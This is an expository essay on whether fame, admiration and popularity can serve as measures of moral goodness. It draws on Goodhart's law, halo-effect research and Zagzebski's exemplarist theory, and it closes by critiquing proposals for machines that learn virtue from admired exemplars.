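# Fame, admiration and popularity as measures of moral goodness

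## Why fame, admiration and popularity are used as signs of goodness

A moral exemplar is a person whose character and conduct are good enough for others to learn from. Parents and teachers point children towards such people, churches record their lives, and some designers of AI systems have proposed that machines should learn from them too. Before this learning can start, somebody has to choose the exemplars. Exemplar selection is any procedure for making that choice, whether a committee votes, a teenager picks a hero or a program ranks the names in a database.

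Nobody can observe a person's goodness directly. Moral goodness is the quality of someone's character and conduct towards others, whether or not anyone knows of it. Its settled traits, such as honesty or patience, are called virtues. Much of the conduct that matters happens in private, and even a witness to a generous act may not know the motive. Someone making a list of good people therefore uses a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that they cannot measure directly. Examples include the number of people who have heard of a person and the number who admire her.

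It makes some sense to treat fame, admiration and popularity as signs of goodness, because other people have seen conduct that someone listing good people has not, and their responses pool some of what they saw. If kindness tends to earn admiration, then having many admirers is some evidence of kindness. The open questions are how strong that evidence is and whether it still holds when someone selects the most admired people.

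### Five things that come apart

Fame is how many people know of someone, whatever they think of that person. According to ancient writers, Herostratus burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus to make his name remembered, and it is still known today. Admiration is the emotion of looking up to someone for an excellence, moral or not. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has built a moral theory on identifying good people through admiration, but an audience can also admire a violinist's playing without knowing how he treats his children.

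Popularity is a count of favourable or attentive responses, such as votes, followers, links, page views or citations. A murder trial can draw more page views than a charity even if no reader admires the defendant. Reputation is what people believe about someone's character, and those beliefs can be wrong. Bernard Madoff passed for a trustworthy financier and a generous donor until his arrest in December 2008 for one of the largest frauds in history. A person can also be good without any of these. A woman who has nursed a disabled brother for thirty years may have no followers and only a dozen neighbours who know about it.

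Of the four signals, reputation is the best proxy for moral goodness, because it is at least about character. It is also awkward to measure, since someone has to ask people what they believe and why. Fame and popularity have less to do with character, but counts of them already exist, so people compiling a list quickly tend to use these worse proxies.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, which grew out of a problem economists met in the 1970s, holds that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once people select on it or try to raise it. Charles Goodhart (1997) recounts how he came to it in his memoir *Whither Now?*. The Bank of England had asked him to estimate how much money people in Britain would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used this as one argument for dropping its direct controls on bank lending, because if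 it held, interest rates alone could limit the money supply. The new policy came in 1971. Banks then competed for deposits by offering much better interest, the broad measure of money grew rapidly, and Goodhart's equation for it failed within a couple of years, though his equation for a narrower measure kept working.

Goodhart was intrigued that these equations had also gone wrong in most other developed countries between 1972 and 1974. The worst failure was almost always in the equation for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He made this observation in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. In the memoir, he remembers writing that when a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, the regularity "will collapse". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant,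 2018) quotes the milder original, that the regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from *'Improving ratings'*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 commentary on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was that the more everyone expects an upper-second-class examination result, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Goodhart found it slightly odd that his public reputation rested largely on a minor footnote, which is a small example of how weakly fame can correspond to the work behind it.

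Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four of the failures that Strathern's sentence groups together. They imagine a regulator (whoever does the choosing) who cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, and who accepts every case where M exceeds some threshold. For a list of exemplars chosen by fame, G is goodness, M is fame, and the threshold is the level of fame needed to get on the list.

Regressional Goodhart can occur without any misconduct. Suppose that M = G + noise, where the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). A case with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also has a lot of positive noise, so its G will be lower than its M. Even if fame partly followed goodness, a list of the thousand most famous people would over-represent those who had been lucky in their publicity. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric.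 It is also fairly benign, since the people above the threshold are still better on average than everyone else.

That reassurance depends on the errors following a bell curve. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), which analyses the same equation, normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form of the law. The result changes when the errors follow a power law, which makes extreme values far more common, and their distribution has a thicker tail than the goal's. Among the highest values of M, the correlation between M and G then turns negative, so being more selective gives worse results. Fame is a worrying candidate for this case because a few people receive an enormous share of public attention, while differences in kindness are presumably much smaller. Still, the equation is a crude model of how people become famous, and the distribution of the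 errors would need to be measured.

Extremal Goodhart arises because a connection observed at ordinary values of a proxy may not hold at extreme ones. The chooser may have fitted a simple rule that was roughly right in the ordinary range, or the mechanism itself may change, as the relation between wind speed and height does above a certain layer of the atmosphere. In a village, the person everyone knows may well be the one who helps everyone, but nobody becomes known to a hundred million strangers by helping each of them personally.

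In causal Goodhart, the regulator intervenes as well as selecting, and the intervention breaks the link between metric and goal. A teacher who changes students' grades doesn't improve their learning, and the grades no longer measure it. Likewise, a foundation that puts an obscure nurse on magazine covers raises her fame without changing her character. The regulator may have been right about how the metric and the goal were related before he intervened.

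Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other people manipulate a measure to serve their own aims. Once people learn that the list draws on fame, someone who wants the benefits of being on it can hire a publicist. This is self-promotion, effort spent on being seen as good rather than on being good. Manheim and Garrabrant connect it with Campbell's law, which holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more people will try to corrupt that indicator. Sometimes the chooser creates the motive. In the (possibly legendary) story behind the term "cobra effect", the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people began to breed them. A generous prize for the most admired benefactor could distort charitable giving in a similar way.

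This sort of manipulation can be hard to detect. In one simple model, the manipulators' goal is uncorrelated with the metric used for selection across the whole population, and the correlation appears only among the cases the regulator has picked. Someone could therefore test fame as a proxy on a random sample of people, find nothing wrong with it, and still end up with a list full of self-promoters.

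### The halo effect

So far the gap between proxy and goal has come from chance, changed circumstances or somebody's interference. Admiration and reputation can also be wrong when raters are honest, because of the halo effect, which is the tendency to let one good impression of a person raise judgments of their unrelated qualities.

The term "halo effect" goes back to the American psychologist Edward Thorndike (1920). In 1915 he had looked at ratings of employees in two large industrial corporations, where each man received separate ratings for qualities such as intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability. The ratings of different qualities were very highly correlated, and all to a similar degree. Thorndike thought the raters probably could not judge each quality independently, and let their general view of the man as "rather good or rather inferior" colour every rating. He found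 the same pattern when army officers rated the men under them.

*Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports some of his army figures. One judge rated 137 aviation cadets, and his marks for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with his marks for physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. When eight judges rated the same men, their marks for general ability as an officer correlated on average at 0.67 with their marks for ability to fly, a highly specialised skill.

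These numbers suggest a halo effect but do not prove one, since bright cadets may really have been fitter and more honest. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) raised this objection to correlational work in general and ran an experiment to avoid it. They filmed two interviews, each about seven minutes long, with the same college lecturer, a Belgian who spoke English with a fairly strong French accent. In one he was warm, respectful of his students and keen on discussion. In the other he was cold and distrustful, and said he set weekly quizzes because students could not otherwise be trusted to do the reading. Each of 118 University of Michigan students watched one interview, then rated how much they would like him as a teacher, as well as his physical appearance, mannerisms and accent.

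Students liked the lecturer more in the warm version, giving him an average of 5.48 on an eight-point scale, compared with 3.18 in the cold one. Most who saw the warm version also found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold one found it irritating. About half of the first group found his accent appealing, and the great majority of the second found it irritating. Because he might have smiled more in the warm version, Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to another 34 students. Their ratings of his looks and mannerisms barely differed between the two versions, so what he said had changed how the students who heard him judged his looks.

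The researchers also asked some of the students whether liking or disliking the lecturer had influenced their other ratings. A majority thought it had made no difference. Those who had seen the cold version tended to get the effect backwards, believing that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him. When pressed in conversation afterwards, most still denied the influence, a few of them heatedly. The experiment used one lecturer and students from one university. It also tested how likeability affects judgments of looks, whereas people compiling a list of exemplars have to worry about errors in the other direction.

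More recent work on faces covers that direction on a much larger scale. *Examining the "attractiveness halo effect" across cultures* (Batres and Shiramizu, 2023) used ratings of 120 faces from participants in 45 countries. In all 11 world regions, faces rated more attractive were also rated more intelligent, responsible, trustworthy, confident, sociable and emotionally stable. Each participant rated the faces on only one trait, so the link cannot come from individual raters giving a face they liked high marks on everything. *Halo effect of faces and bodies* (Freund, Ueshima and colleagues) added body scans to the photographs. In that study, 123 German and 100 Japanese observers judged 165 German men on attractiveness, health, dominance and prosociality (roughly, a disposition to help others), and the results from both groups were mostly consistent.

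Thorndike's problem applies here too, because attractive people might in principle be more trustworthy. Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *What is beautiful is still good*, addressed it by comparing ratings of the same people with and without a beauty filter. They applied a popular filter to photographs of 462 people and had 2,748 participants rate ten images each. No participant saw both versions of the same person, and none knew that half of the pictures were filtered. The filter raised attractiveness ratings by a median of one point on a seven-point scale. It also raised ratings of intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness, although it had changed only people's appearance.

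The halo does not grow in proportion to beauty. Attractiveness predicted ratings of intelligence and trustworthiness much less well among the filtered faces than among the originals. The halo also does not extend to every virtue. Gulati and colleagues cite earlier findings that attractive people strike others as vainer and more materialistic.

The students in Michigan misjudged the lecturer's face even though they could see it. The public has less to go on when judging the character of someone known only for talent, looks or success. People can watch a champion swimmer race for years and know almost nothing about how she treats her coach. Nisbett and Wilson describe a weaker form of the halo effect, in which people fill in what they don't know about someone from what they like about them. This is enough to produce a glowing opinion of the swimmer's character that is partly based on her swimming.

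Asking more people will not remove the error. Averaging cancels mistakes that differ from one rater to the next, but admirers of the same swimmer have all watched the same races. In the filter experiment each image had at least 25 raters, and the halo was still there in the median. Nor is it much use to ask people to set the swimming aside, since most of the Michigan students were sure that they had judged each quality separately. None of this makes the talented worse than anyone else. It means that praise for their character from people who know only their talent is weak evidence, and that a few colleagues who have seen them lose their temper, or keep it, may be worth more than a million fans. (No experiment described here tested directly whether talent raises ratings of honesty. Thorndike's 0.64 between intelligence and character comes nearest, and it is only a correlation.)

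### From public opinion to training text

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and it learns about people from what others have written. Writers produce far more about well-known people than about anyone else, in news stories, biographies, interviews and forum arguments. How much they write depends heavily on media salience, which is how often and how prominently the media present a person. Writers also go beyond the facts when they praise people in obituaries, gush about them on fan pages, or copy adjectives from earlier articles.

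When a designer asks a language model to name good people or rate the character of well-known ones, the model draws on training text that contains more about famous people and is mostly coloured by reputation. A woman who nursed her brother probably doesn't appear in it. The text also includes court reports, exposés and hostile biographies, so a model trained on a lot of text about someone has not necessarily been trained on a lot of flattery. Experiments are needed to show how the model weighs flattering text against critical text.

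## Zagzebski's theory of finding good people by admiring them

Linda Zagzebski, of the University of Oklahoma, bases her exemplarist moral theory on admiration, although halo effects may make it seem a poor place to start. In her theory, words such as "virtue" and "duty" get their meaning from the people we admire. She set it out in two articles and then a book, *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017). It is probably the fullest philosophical defence of admiration as a guide to goodness, but it defends something much narrower than counting admirers.

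Modern moral theorists usually begin with a concept and try to anchor it in something outside morality. Kant anchored right action in reason, and hedonistic utilitarians anchor the good in the natural desire for pleasure. Zagzebski (2010), in *Exemplarist Virtue Theory*, doubts that these attempts succeed and begins with people instead. She compares a moral theory to a map. A traveller cannot use a map until she matches a point on it to a place she can see, which is why street maps carry a mark reading "You are here". Admirable people serve as that mark in Zagzebski's theory. Zagzebski (2013), in *Moral exemplars in theory and practice*, adds a practical reason for beginning with them. A map is no help to someone who doesn't want to make the journey, but people who admire someone usually want to become more like her.

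### "Water" and "good person"

The method comes from the theory of direct reference, which the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. A speaker who says "hammer" refers to whatever fits a description he already has in mind, roughly a tool for driving in nails. But on Kripke and Putnam's account, "water" refers to whatever is the same liquid as *that*, where the speaker points to a sample. Because the sample fixes the reference, people could talk about the same stuff we drink for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it is H2O, even though some of their beliefs about it were false.

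Not every speaker has to be good at pointing out what a word refers to. Putnam was bad at recognising elm trees, but he could still talk about elms because other people could recognise them.

Zagzebski proposes that good persons are "persons like that", pointing to Francis of Assisi, Confucius or Jesus as one might point to a glass of water to define water. People can refer to good persons without knowing what makes them good, and a community can even hold false beliefs about it, as long as some of its members can pick out exemplars. She then defines other moral terms by reference to these exemplars. A virtue is a trait that we admire in an admirable person. A right act in given circumstances is what an admirable person would take the balance of reasons to favour most. A duty is an act that an admirable person would feel compelled to do and guilty for not doing. A good state of affairs is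 one that admirable people aim at, and a good life is one that they desire.

These definitions are deliberately thin. Like "water is stuff like that", they identify what to investigate without settling what the investigation will find. Zagzebski accepts that the result might be disappointing. Lake water and rain could have turned out to have different chemical structures, and "good person" could turn out to be more like "tasty drink" than "water", a term for things with no shared underlying structure. She thinks it more plausible that there are several ways of being good. Her 2017 book, *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, portrays three exemplars, and Birondo (2017) explains in a review that each has a dominant virtue. The hero is Leopold Socha, a Polish sewer inspector who hid people from the Nazis, and his virtue is courage. The saint is Jean Vanier, who founded the L'Arche communities, where people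 with and without learning disabilities live together, and his virtue is charity. The sage is Confucius, whose virtue is wisdom.

The analogy with water is weakest when it comes to choosing examples. People can hardly be wrong about most of what they call water, because the word refers to whatever is like their samples. But in 2010 Zagzebski allowed that a whole community could choose its exemplars so badly that its concept of goodness was mistaken, and the only protection against this is that admiration is generally trustworthy. By 2013 she was more confident. She thought that we could not be wrong about most exemplars, and that a group who routinely called brutal, greedy and envious people "good" would mean something different by the word. The earlier position is more useful to anyone choosing exemplars, because a list of brutal people is no safer to learn from if those who compiled it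 meant something different by "good".

### Admiration that survives reflection

Zagzebski's theory therefore depends heavily on whether people can trust their admiration. She holds that an emotion may or may not fit its object. A review of her 2015 Gifford Lectures gives the example of anger at someone who has just offered us a gift, which is a mistake. Admiration can be mistaken too, so Zagzebski relies on it only when people still feel it after reflection and it withstands criticism from others. She admits that even then it may be wrong, but points out that eyesight and memory can also be wrong. Critics think she trusts admiration too much. Wilson and Watson, in *Review Essay*, name its fallibility as an important challenge to the book, and *Admiration, Affectivity, and Value* draws on Spinoza, Adam Smith, Kierkegaard and Nietzsche for largely sceptical views of the emotion.

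Birondo quotes a passage from the book in which the test of an emotion is whether it "survives reflection over time on our total set of psychic states", while the person does her best to make those states fit their objects. In practice, she might compare the person she admires with others she admires, ask whether people she trusts feel the same way, and consider new facts. Stueber (2023), in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, gives selfish motives as one kind of fact that reduces admiration, but complains that the book says little about what else should count.

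Socha hid a group of people in the city's sewers for months, brought them food and risked his life, and many of them survived. He had also been a thief, helped at first only because they paid him, and apparently hoped that the rescue would redeem his past sins. When the survivors came out, he is said to have proudly told bystanders, "These are my Jews." Zagzebski still counts him as an exemplar of courage, while Birondo expects moral concern to temper some people's admiration. Both needed more than a one-line summary of the rescue to reach a considered view.

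An admirer also has to separate different kinds of excellence. Stueber reports that Zagzebski treats admiration for perfect teeth, good hair or height as different from the kind her theory needs. She concentrates on acquired excellences because morality deals with things that we control or that could have been otherwise. People can also try to imitate an acquired excellence, even if only indirectly. For example, Zagzebski admires Robert Falcon Scott, who died with his companions in 1912 on their expedition to the South Pole. She doesn't want to go there, but she would like to be the kind of person who could do such a thing.

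This distinction excludes height and good hair, but not the violinist's skill, which took decades of practice. It may also exclude too much, since some people owe part of their patience to a placid temperament. Zagzebski's 2017 definition of virtue is a little narrower. It requires a virtue to include an emotion that directs the person towards an end, and it requires the person to reach that end reliably. A violinist who loves music could still meet both conditions.

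The theory relies on stories and research to find out what makes exemplars good and whether they really are good, much as people relied on chemistry to find out what water is. Zagzebski regards narratives as detailed observations of persons. She also welcomes psychological studies, such as one by Lawrence Walker and Karl Hennig that suggested three types of exemplar (just, brave and caring). Such evidence might show that a trait everyone praised in Francis had little to do with his goodness. Outsiders can help too, because they often notice what is missing in another community's heroes.

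However, a psychologist who studies exemplars must first choose them, and if she chooses people she admires, her results cannot show that admiration is a good way to find exemplars. Zagzebski said in 2013 that it would be interesting to compare exemplars chosen by admiration with those chosen by other methods.

### Whether admiration needs moral concepts first

The philosopher Sophia Vasalou lists wit, a fine figure and taste in furnishing among the things that people admire, and Stueber adds money, fame and physical prowess. He also recalls Adam Smith's warning that admiration for the rich and powerful does more than anything else to corrupt our moral sentiments. We therefore have to separate moral admiration from other kinds, and Stueber doubts that we can do this without moral concepts. Kant made the same point when he argued that we must compare even Jesus with our ideal of moral perfection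 before we can recognise him as good.

Stueber gives an example from his boyhood in 1970s Germany, when he admired Gerd Müller, a striker in the team that won the 1974 World Cup. He and his friends had good reasons to pretend to be Müller, but they knew these reasons were optional, since nobody is obliged to become a footballer. Anyone who grounds morality in admiration has to explain why imitating an honest person is not optional in the same way. Replying that honesty is a moral excellence doesn't help, because it assumes the distinction in dispute. Zagzebski answers that when we admire someone's character, we take up that person's point of view and acquire their reasons for acting. Stueber objects that he can imagine Müller's reasons for playing football without making them his own.

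He also cites evidence that three-year-olds already know hitting is wrong even if a teacher permits it, but that children understand only later that some good acts go beyond duty. This suggests that a sense of what is forbidden comes before moral admiration. Zagzebski concedes part of this, since she accepts that no society could exist without a shared sense of what is intolerable.

A defender can reply that people can sort things before they can define them. They told water from wine long before there was any chemistry, and a child may recoil from a champion who kicks his dog without having a definition of cruelty. That seems right, but the child's reaction is closer to contempt than to admiration. Contempt also has a role in the 2017 book, though Birondo finds it bewildering that Zagzebski is unwilling to name contemptible people other than Hitler. So Stueber has a good case that admiration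 cannot be the whole foundation of morality. His objection matters less for choosing exemplars in practice, because people may use what they already know about cruelty to rule out candidates.

### Culture, gender and the people we trust

Kotsonis (2020), in *On the limitations of moral exemplarism*, argues that culture largely determines whom a person finds admirable before she begins to reflect. Owning slaves was normal in classical Athens and did not stop a man from being admired, so an Athenian who judged by admiration would probably not have found slavery wrong. Admiration may also teach men and women different lessons. Homer's audience admired Odysseus for his cleverness and bravery, and Penelope for her patience and loyalty to her husband. Kotsonis sees a similar division in Hollywood, and cites a count of 267 films with only men as police action heroes and 24 with women in that role.

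Nazi Germany is the hardest case for the theory, and Zagzebski anticipated it. In a passage that Kotsonis quotes from her book, she suggests that a conscientious Nazi would compare Hitler with other people he admired, and his own reaction with the emotions of people he trusted. He might then have seen that something was wrong, though she offers this only as a hypothesis. Kotsonis replies that only a small minority of Germans were critical of the propaganda, and that they were presumably the most virtuous, who least needed exemplars. *Rethinking emulation* (2025) objects that the theory does not explain how people develop the practical wisdom they would need. Stueber adds that people tend to trust their own group. A Nazi who compared his feelings with those of people he trusted would therefore have been comparing them mostly with the feelings of other Nazis.

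These problems are serious, but moral theories can have them too. Aristotle had an elaborate theory and used it to defend slavery. Kotsonis also doesn't claim that culture determines everything, since not all Germans supported Hitler. Zagzebski's best remedy is her suggestion that people compare exemplars across cultures. If a Christian who grew up with other heroes comes to admire Confucius, her admiration is better evidence of his goodness than the admiration of another person raised to revere him. This check works only if the people choosing exemplars seek out such outsiders and listen when they disagree.

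Some disagreements will remain, and Birondo worries that the theory can seem to settle them by "some kind of cosmic Gallup poll". In a remark that Kotsonis quotes, Zagzebski says that a democratic vote does not decide who counts as a good person, because some members of a community have more say than others. She also thinks that those with the most say have been the powerful rather than the best qualified.

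### Whether it is wrong to admire good people

According to a Kantian objection, morally admiring even a good exemplar violates the admirer's duty of self-respect. This would help explain why exemplars typically shun admiration. Critics who raise this objection also cite findings that admiration makes people passive instead of prompting them to improve.

The first charge rests on confusing a person's worth with her excellence. A man who admires his neighbour's patience thinks she is more patient than he is, but he need not think he matters less. The evidence on the second charge is mixed. In *Talent, Skill, and Celebrity*, Robb and Archer cite several psychological studies in which admiring someone often led to a desire to emulate them. The effect may depend on how much better the exemplar is than the admirer. Zagzebski recommends that beginners imitate people who are better than they are,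 but not so much better that they cannot see how to become like them.

The observation that exemplars shun admiration matters more for choosing exemplars than the argument about self-respect does. If good people tend to avoid attention, fewer of them will be widely admired than their goodness would suggest. People who enjoy attention will take their places on the list, even if nobody deliberately promotes them.

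### The talents of celebrities

Robb and Archer argue that staying famous takes skill. They reject the historian Daniel Boorstin's 1962 complaint that a celebrity is a person "known for his well-knownness", and more recent commentators' claim that the public now admires celebrities merely for being celebrities. A celebrity has to judge how much exposure her image should get, adapt it as public taste changes, build a sense of closeness with strangers and cope with abuse. Paris Hilton, for example, took the lead role in the reality show *The Simple Life* against her managers' advice and built a lasting brand on its success.

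Robb and Archer may well be right that this is a talent, but their defence makes celebrity look like a worse sign of goodness. The skills they describe are partly acquired, so Zagzebski's distinction between natural and acquired excellence does not exclude them. One is making people feel that they know someone they have never met. Britney Spears's fans protested and raised money for her during the thirteen years when a conservatorship controlled her affairs. Their concern was real, and in this case it led them to act generously, but they knew her only through her public persona. A fan who already feels close to a singer has little reason to check whether the persona is accurate.

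### When every available story is favourable

Fruh (2023), in *Fitting Admiration*, argues that we should admire achievements rather than the people behind them, partly because admirers seldom know enough to judge character. Zagzebski would not go that far. She thinks learners should try to acquire an exemplar's traits before they copy her acts, since an act that suits a wise person may lead a weaker one into temptation. But her conditions also rule out most admiration from a distance. She trusts admiration only when people have reflected on it and exposed it to criticism, which they can do properly only if they know a good deal about the exemplar's life. A singer can therefore gain a million followers whose admiration does not meet these conditions.

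The theory therefore offers no support for counting admirers. A botanist who wants to know whether a tree is an elm does not poll the public, and the nearest thing to an expert on someone's character is a colleague or relative, perhaps one with reason to complain. (The formal version of the theory for machines does count admirers, and needs a defence of its own.)

Even careful admirers depend on what others have told them. Zagzebski admits in the 2017 book that political, religious and educational authorities and the media can control narratives. She answers, in a passage that Kotsonis quotes, that readers can test a narrator's view against their own responses, and that a story often contains more than its narrator can distort. This sometimes works, as when Socha's boast about "my Jews" makes a careful reader hesitate in the middle of a story of heroic rescue. But a reader can use such a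 detail only if someone has recorded it. If every biographer has left it out, through ignorance or discretion, the reader needs a new witness, because reflection won't reveal it and her trusted friends can't help if they have read the same books.

Zagzebski chose Jean Vanier as her example of a saint in her 2017 book, when public accounts of him were overwhelmingly favourable. In 2020, the year after he died, an inquiry commissioned by L'Arche concluded that he had sexually abused at least six women, based on their own testimony.

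## A machine design that counts admirers

Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), three researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, turned Zagzebski's theory into definitions that a computer can reason with. In *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, they call their formalisation "embryonic", and it is an early proposal rather than a working robot. Researchers had often put rule-based ethics and utilitarianism into formal logic, but had done little of this for virtue ethics, in which the best act is the one a virtuous person would perform. The three don't claim that machines should follow virtue ethics, but they suspect that people would find a robot with stable traits easier to understand.

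They ask when we can call an agent virtuous and what a virtue is. They answer the first question by counting the agent's admirers.

### From a good deed to a virtuous person

The definitions start from utility, a number for how good a state of the world is at a given time. For a state f at time y, the utility is μ(f, y). An event e starts some states and ends others, and its total utility ν runs up to some future cut-off H:

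ν(e, t) = Σ (from y = t+1 to H) [ Σ μ(f, y) over the states e starts − Σ μ(f, y) over the states e ends ]

If hunger is worth −5 and a full stomach +2, a meal that replaces one with the other is worth 7 per time step.

Admiration comes next. The authors adapt it from the OCC model, a psychological account of emotions that many computer scientists use, in which to admire is to approve of someone else's praiseworthy action. With the time markers left out, an agent a admires agent b's action α under these conditions:

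admires(a, b, α) ↔ Θ(a) ∧ B(a, P)

In words, a is pleased (Θ) and believes (B) the claim P, which has three parts: b is someone else (a ≠ b), b has already done the act, and the act had positive utility (ν > 0). An earlier draft, *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018), explains that Θ allows for differences in temperament. An agent is easily swayed if Θ always holds for it, and has no emotions if Θ never holds. The draft was also stricter, because it required the admirer to believe that the act had no bad effects at all, while the later version requires only that the total be positive. Under the draft, a surgeon who saved a patient but left a scar would have earned no admiration.

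A learner l treats someone, e, as an exemplar once e has triggered l's admiration n times or more:

Exemplar(e, l) ↔ there are at least n times t at which, for some action α, admires(l, e, α) holds

The printed formula uses a symbol that normally means "exactly n", so a learner who admired someone more than n times would have to drop her. The intended rule is clearly the one in the paper's prose. The formula counts how many times the learner admires someone, not how many deeds she is admired for, so a single donation is enough if the learner admires it on n different days.

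The learner then looks for the exemplar's traits. A trait ⟨σ, α⟩ pairs a kind of situation with a kind of action, and an agent has it if she has performed the action in at least m situations of that kind. Someone who is truthful with Alice, Bob and Charlie has the trait of being truthful with anyone she talks to. The program generalises by replacing the names with a variable, which takes only a few cases. Once the learner believes that an exemplar has a trait τ, she adopts it:

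LearnTrait(l, τ, t) ↔ ∃e [Exemplar(e, l) ∧ B(l, t, Trait(τ, e))]

From then on, she performs the action whenever the situation arises. Finally, a person s is "n-virtuous" if at least n agents regard s as an exemplar:

Vₙ(s) ↔ ∃≥n a: Exemplar(s, a)

The learning rule lets the learner copy far too many traits. A learner who admires a chef for feeding the homeless, and believes that he screams at his kitchen staff, will start screaming at her own staff. The rule thus builds the halo effect into the learner's inferences. Zagzebski's own definition avoids this problem because she defines a virtue as a trait that we admire in an admirable person, and few people admire a chef for screaming at his staff.

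The definition of a trait has a similar weakness. It counts only the occasions on which someone told the truth, so a habitual liar with m honest moments has the trait of honesty. The draft required the action in a large fraction of the situations where the person could have done something else. The later version omits this requirement, which would be worth restoring.

### The honest seller

Govindarajulu and colleagues report one simulation, which took 3.6 seconds to run on a program that proves theorems in their logic. In a small marketplace, a seller can tell the truth or lie about whether an item is new or old. Agent a has one new item and one old one, and describes both accurately when asked. Agent d observes this, has beliefs about what a knows, and regards a as an exemplar. From this, d learns a form of honesty: if d believes that something is true and that saying it has positive utility,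 d says it. When asked about a third item, which is old, d answers correctly.

The simulation shows that the definitions fit together well enough for a computer to draw a conclusion from them. It does not test how a machine would find a good person, because the programmers told it whom to admire. The input, printed in the conference version of the paper (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues, 2019), includes the line "Admire d a". The simulation had no dishonest seller to reject and no crowd of observers to count. The honesty that d learned is also conditional, so a dealer who thought that mentioning a scratch would do more harm than good could keep quiet about it without breaking the rule.

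Whether the scratch is worth mentioning depends on the utility function. The draft assumes a function that is "either acquired or given to us" and leaves its nature and source to future research. It also leaves open how to handle uncertainty, how to learn more complex traits, and how the model would work in realistic cases.

The missing utility function is the most serious of these gaps, because an observer who values the wrong things will admire the wrong people. But if a designer already had a trustworthy utility function, her machine could use it to choose actions directly, without exemplars, which would be consequentialism. The authors make the same objection to the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who defines virtues as loving good states of affairs and hating bad ones. They want to be shown how his account differs from consequentialism, but their own account of admiration also depends on good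 and bad states. They could reply that a machine might learn traits where consequences are easy to score, then rely on those traits where consequences are hard to score. That seems a reasonable use for exemplars, though it still requires a sound way of scoring the easy cases.

### Three neighbours and three thousand readers

Suppose that a woman cooks for a sick neighbour every evening, and three people know about it. All three admire her often enough to regard her as an exemplar. A businessman gives money to a hospital, and 3,000 people read about it. The designer sets the number of agents needed for virtue at n = 100. (The paper uses the letter n for this number and for the number of times each person must feel admiration, but the two can differ.)

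At first, 90 of the businessman's readers regard him as an exemplar. The rest think the gift was too small to do any good, or suspect that he wanted his name on a building. Then his publicist releases a film in which the gift pays for a new children's ward, and 30 more readers begin to regard him as an exemplar.

| Person | Observers | Regard the person as an exemplar | Share of observers | 100-virtuous? |
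|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour who cooks | 3 | 3 | 100% | No |
| Donor before the film | 3,000 | 90 | 3% | No |
| Donor after the film | 3,000 | 120 | 4% | Yes |

The woman has only three observers, so she cannot qualify, no matter what she does. The donor qualifies even though 96 per cent of his observers are unimpressed. Some may despise him, but their contempt does not reduce his score. The authors mention the role that contempt plays in Zagzebski's theory, but they do not formalise it.

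Lowering the threshold doesn't help. At n = 3 the woman qualifies, but so does the donor, even before the film. Using the share of observers who admire a person, instead of their number, would put her ahead, at 100 per cent to his 4. But it would also give a perfect score to anyone whose only observer admires him.

The film worked without changing the donor or his gift, because everything the definition requires of the deed falls inside the belief operator B. Observers must believe that the act took place and did some good, but neither has to be true. In the theory's informal summary, an admirer perceives the act, but the formula requires only belief, so a press release about a gift that never reached the hospital could have the same effect. The condition a ≠ b prevents the donor from counting himself among his admirers, but it doesn't exclude his employees. The logic also treats non-human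 actors as agents, so a hundred automated accounts might also count as admirers if they could be said to be pleased.

The paper says that a person's status as an exemplar can change, but its formula for an exemplar doesn't include a date, so past admiration still counts. Jean Vanier would remain n-virtuous for ever because enough people admired him before he was exposed in 2020.

The paper's formula for when we "can say" that an agent is virtuous is a plausible account of when a community would call someone virtuous, but that is close to a definition of reputation. The formula also drops the safeguard that Zagzebski relies on, since it counts even admiration that would not survive reflection.

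### When any common habit is a virtue

In prose, the answer to the second question is that an n-virtue is a trait possessed by at least n virtuous agents. The printed formula is different:

Gₙ(τ) ↔ ∃≥n a: Trait(τ, a)

It requires only that at least n agents have the trait, and they need not be virtuous. If a hundred people habitually jump queues, queue-jumping is a 100-virtue. The conference version repeats the formula unchanged. This is probably a slip, and it is easy to repair by adding the missing condition:

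Gₙ(τ) ↔ ∃≥n a: [Vₙ(a) ∧ Trait(τ, a)]

The repaired formula matches the prose, but it still counts too many traits as virtues. A hundred widely admired people may all check their phones at breakfast, and they may also share the habits that made them admired, such as inviting a photographer when they visit a hospital. The design would then record self-promotion as a virtue, and a machine that copied these people would learn to promote itself.

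In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) considers this and other designs that rely on exemplars, and objects that people may disagree considerably about who should be an exemplar and why. He also cites another philosopher's worry that machines that learn by imitation will be only as virtuous as the people they imitate, and may miss principles that almost everyone accepts. His own simulated agents have no exemplars and learn from experience which dispositions serve the goals he set for them.

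### Choosing exemplars by vote

In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018), two engineers in Munich, suggest that machines learn by inverse reinforcement learning. In this method, a program observes someone's behaviour and infers the goals that would best explain it, and can then train itself to pursue them. They suggest starting with data from accounts of historic exemplars, such as Plutarch's biographies, the Bible and reports about Muhammad. Each "cultural zone" could then democratically choose the exemplars on which to model its machines.

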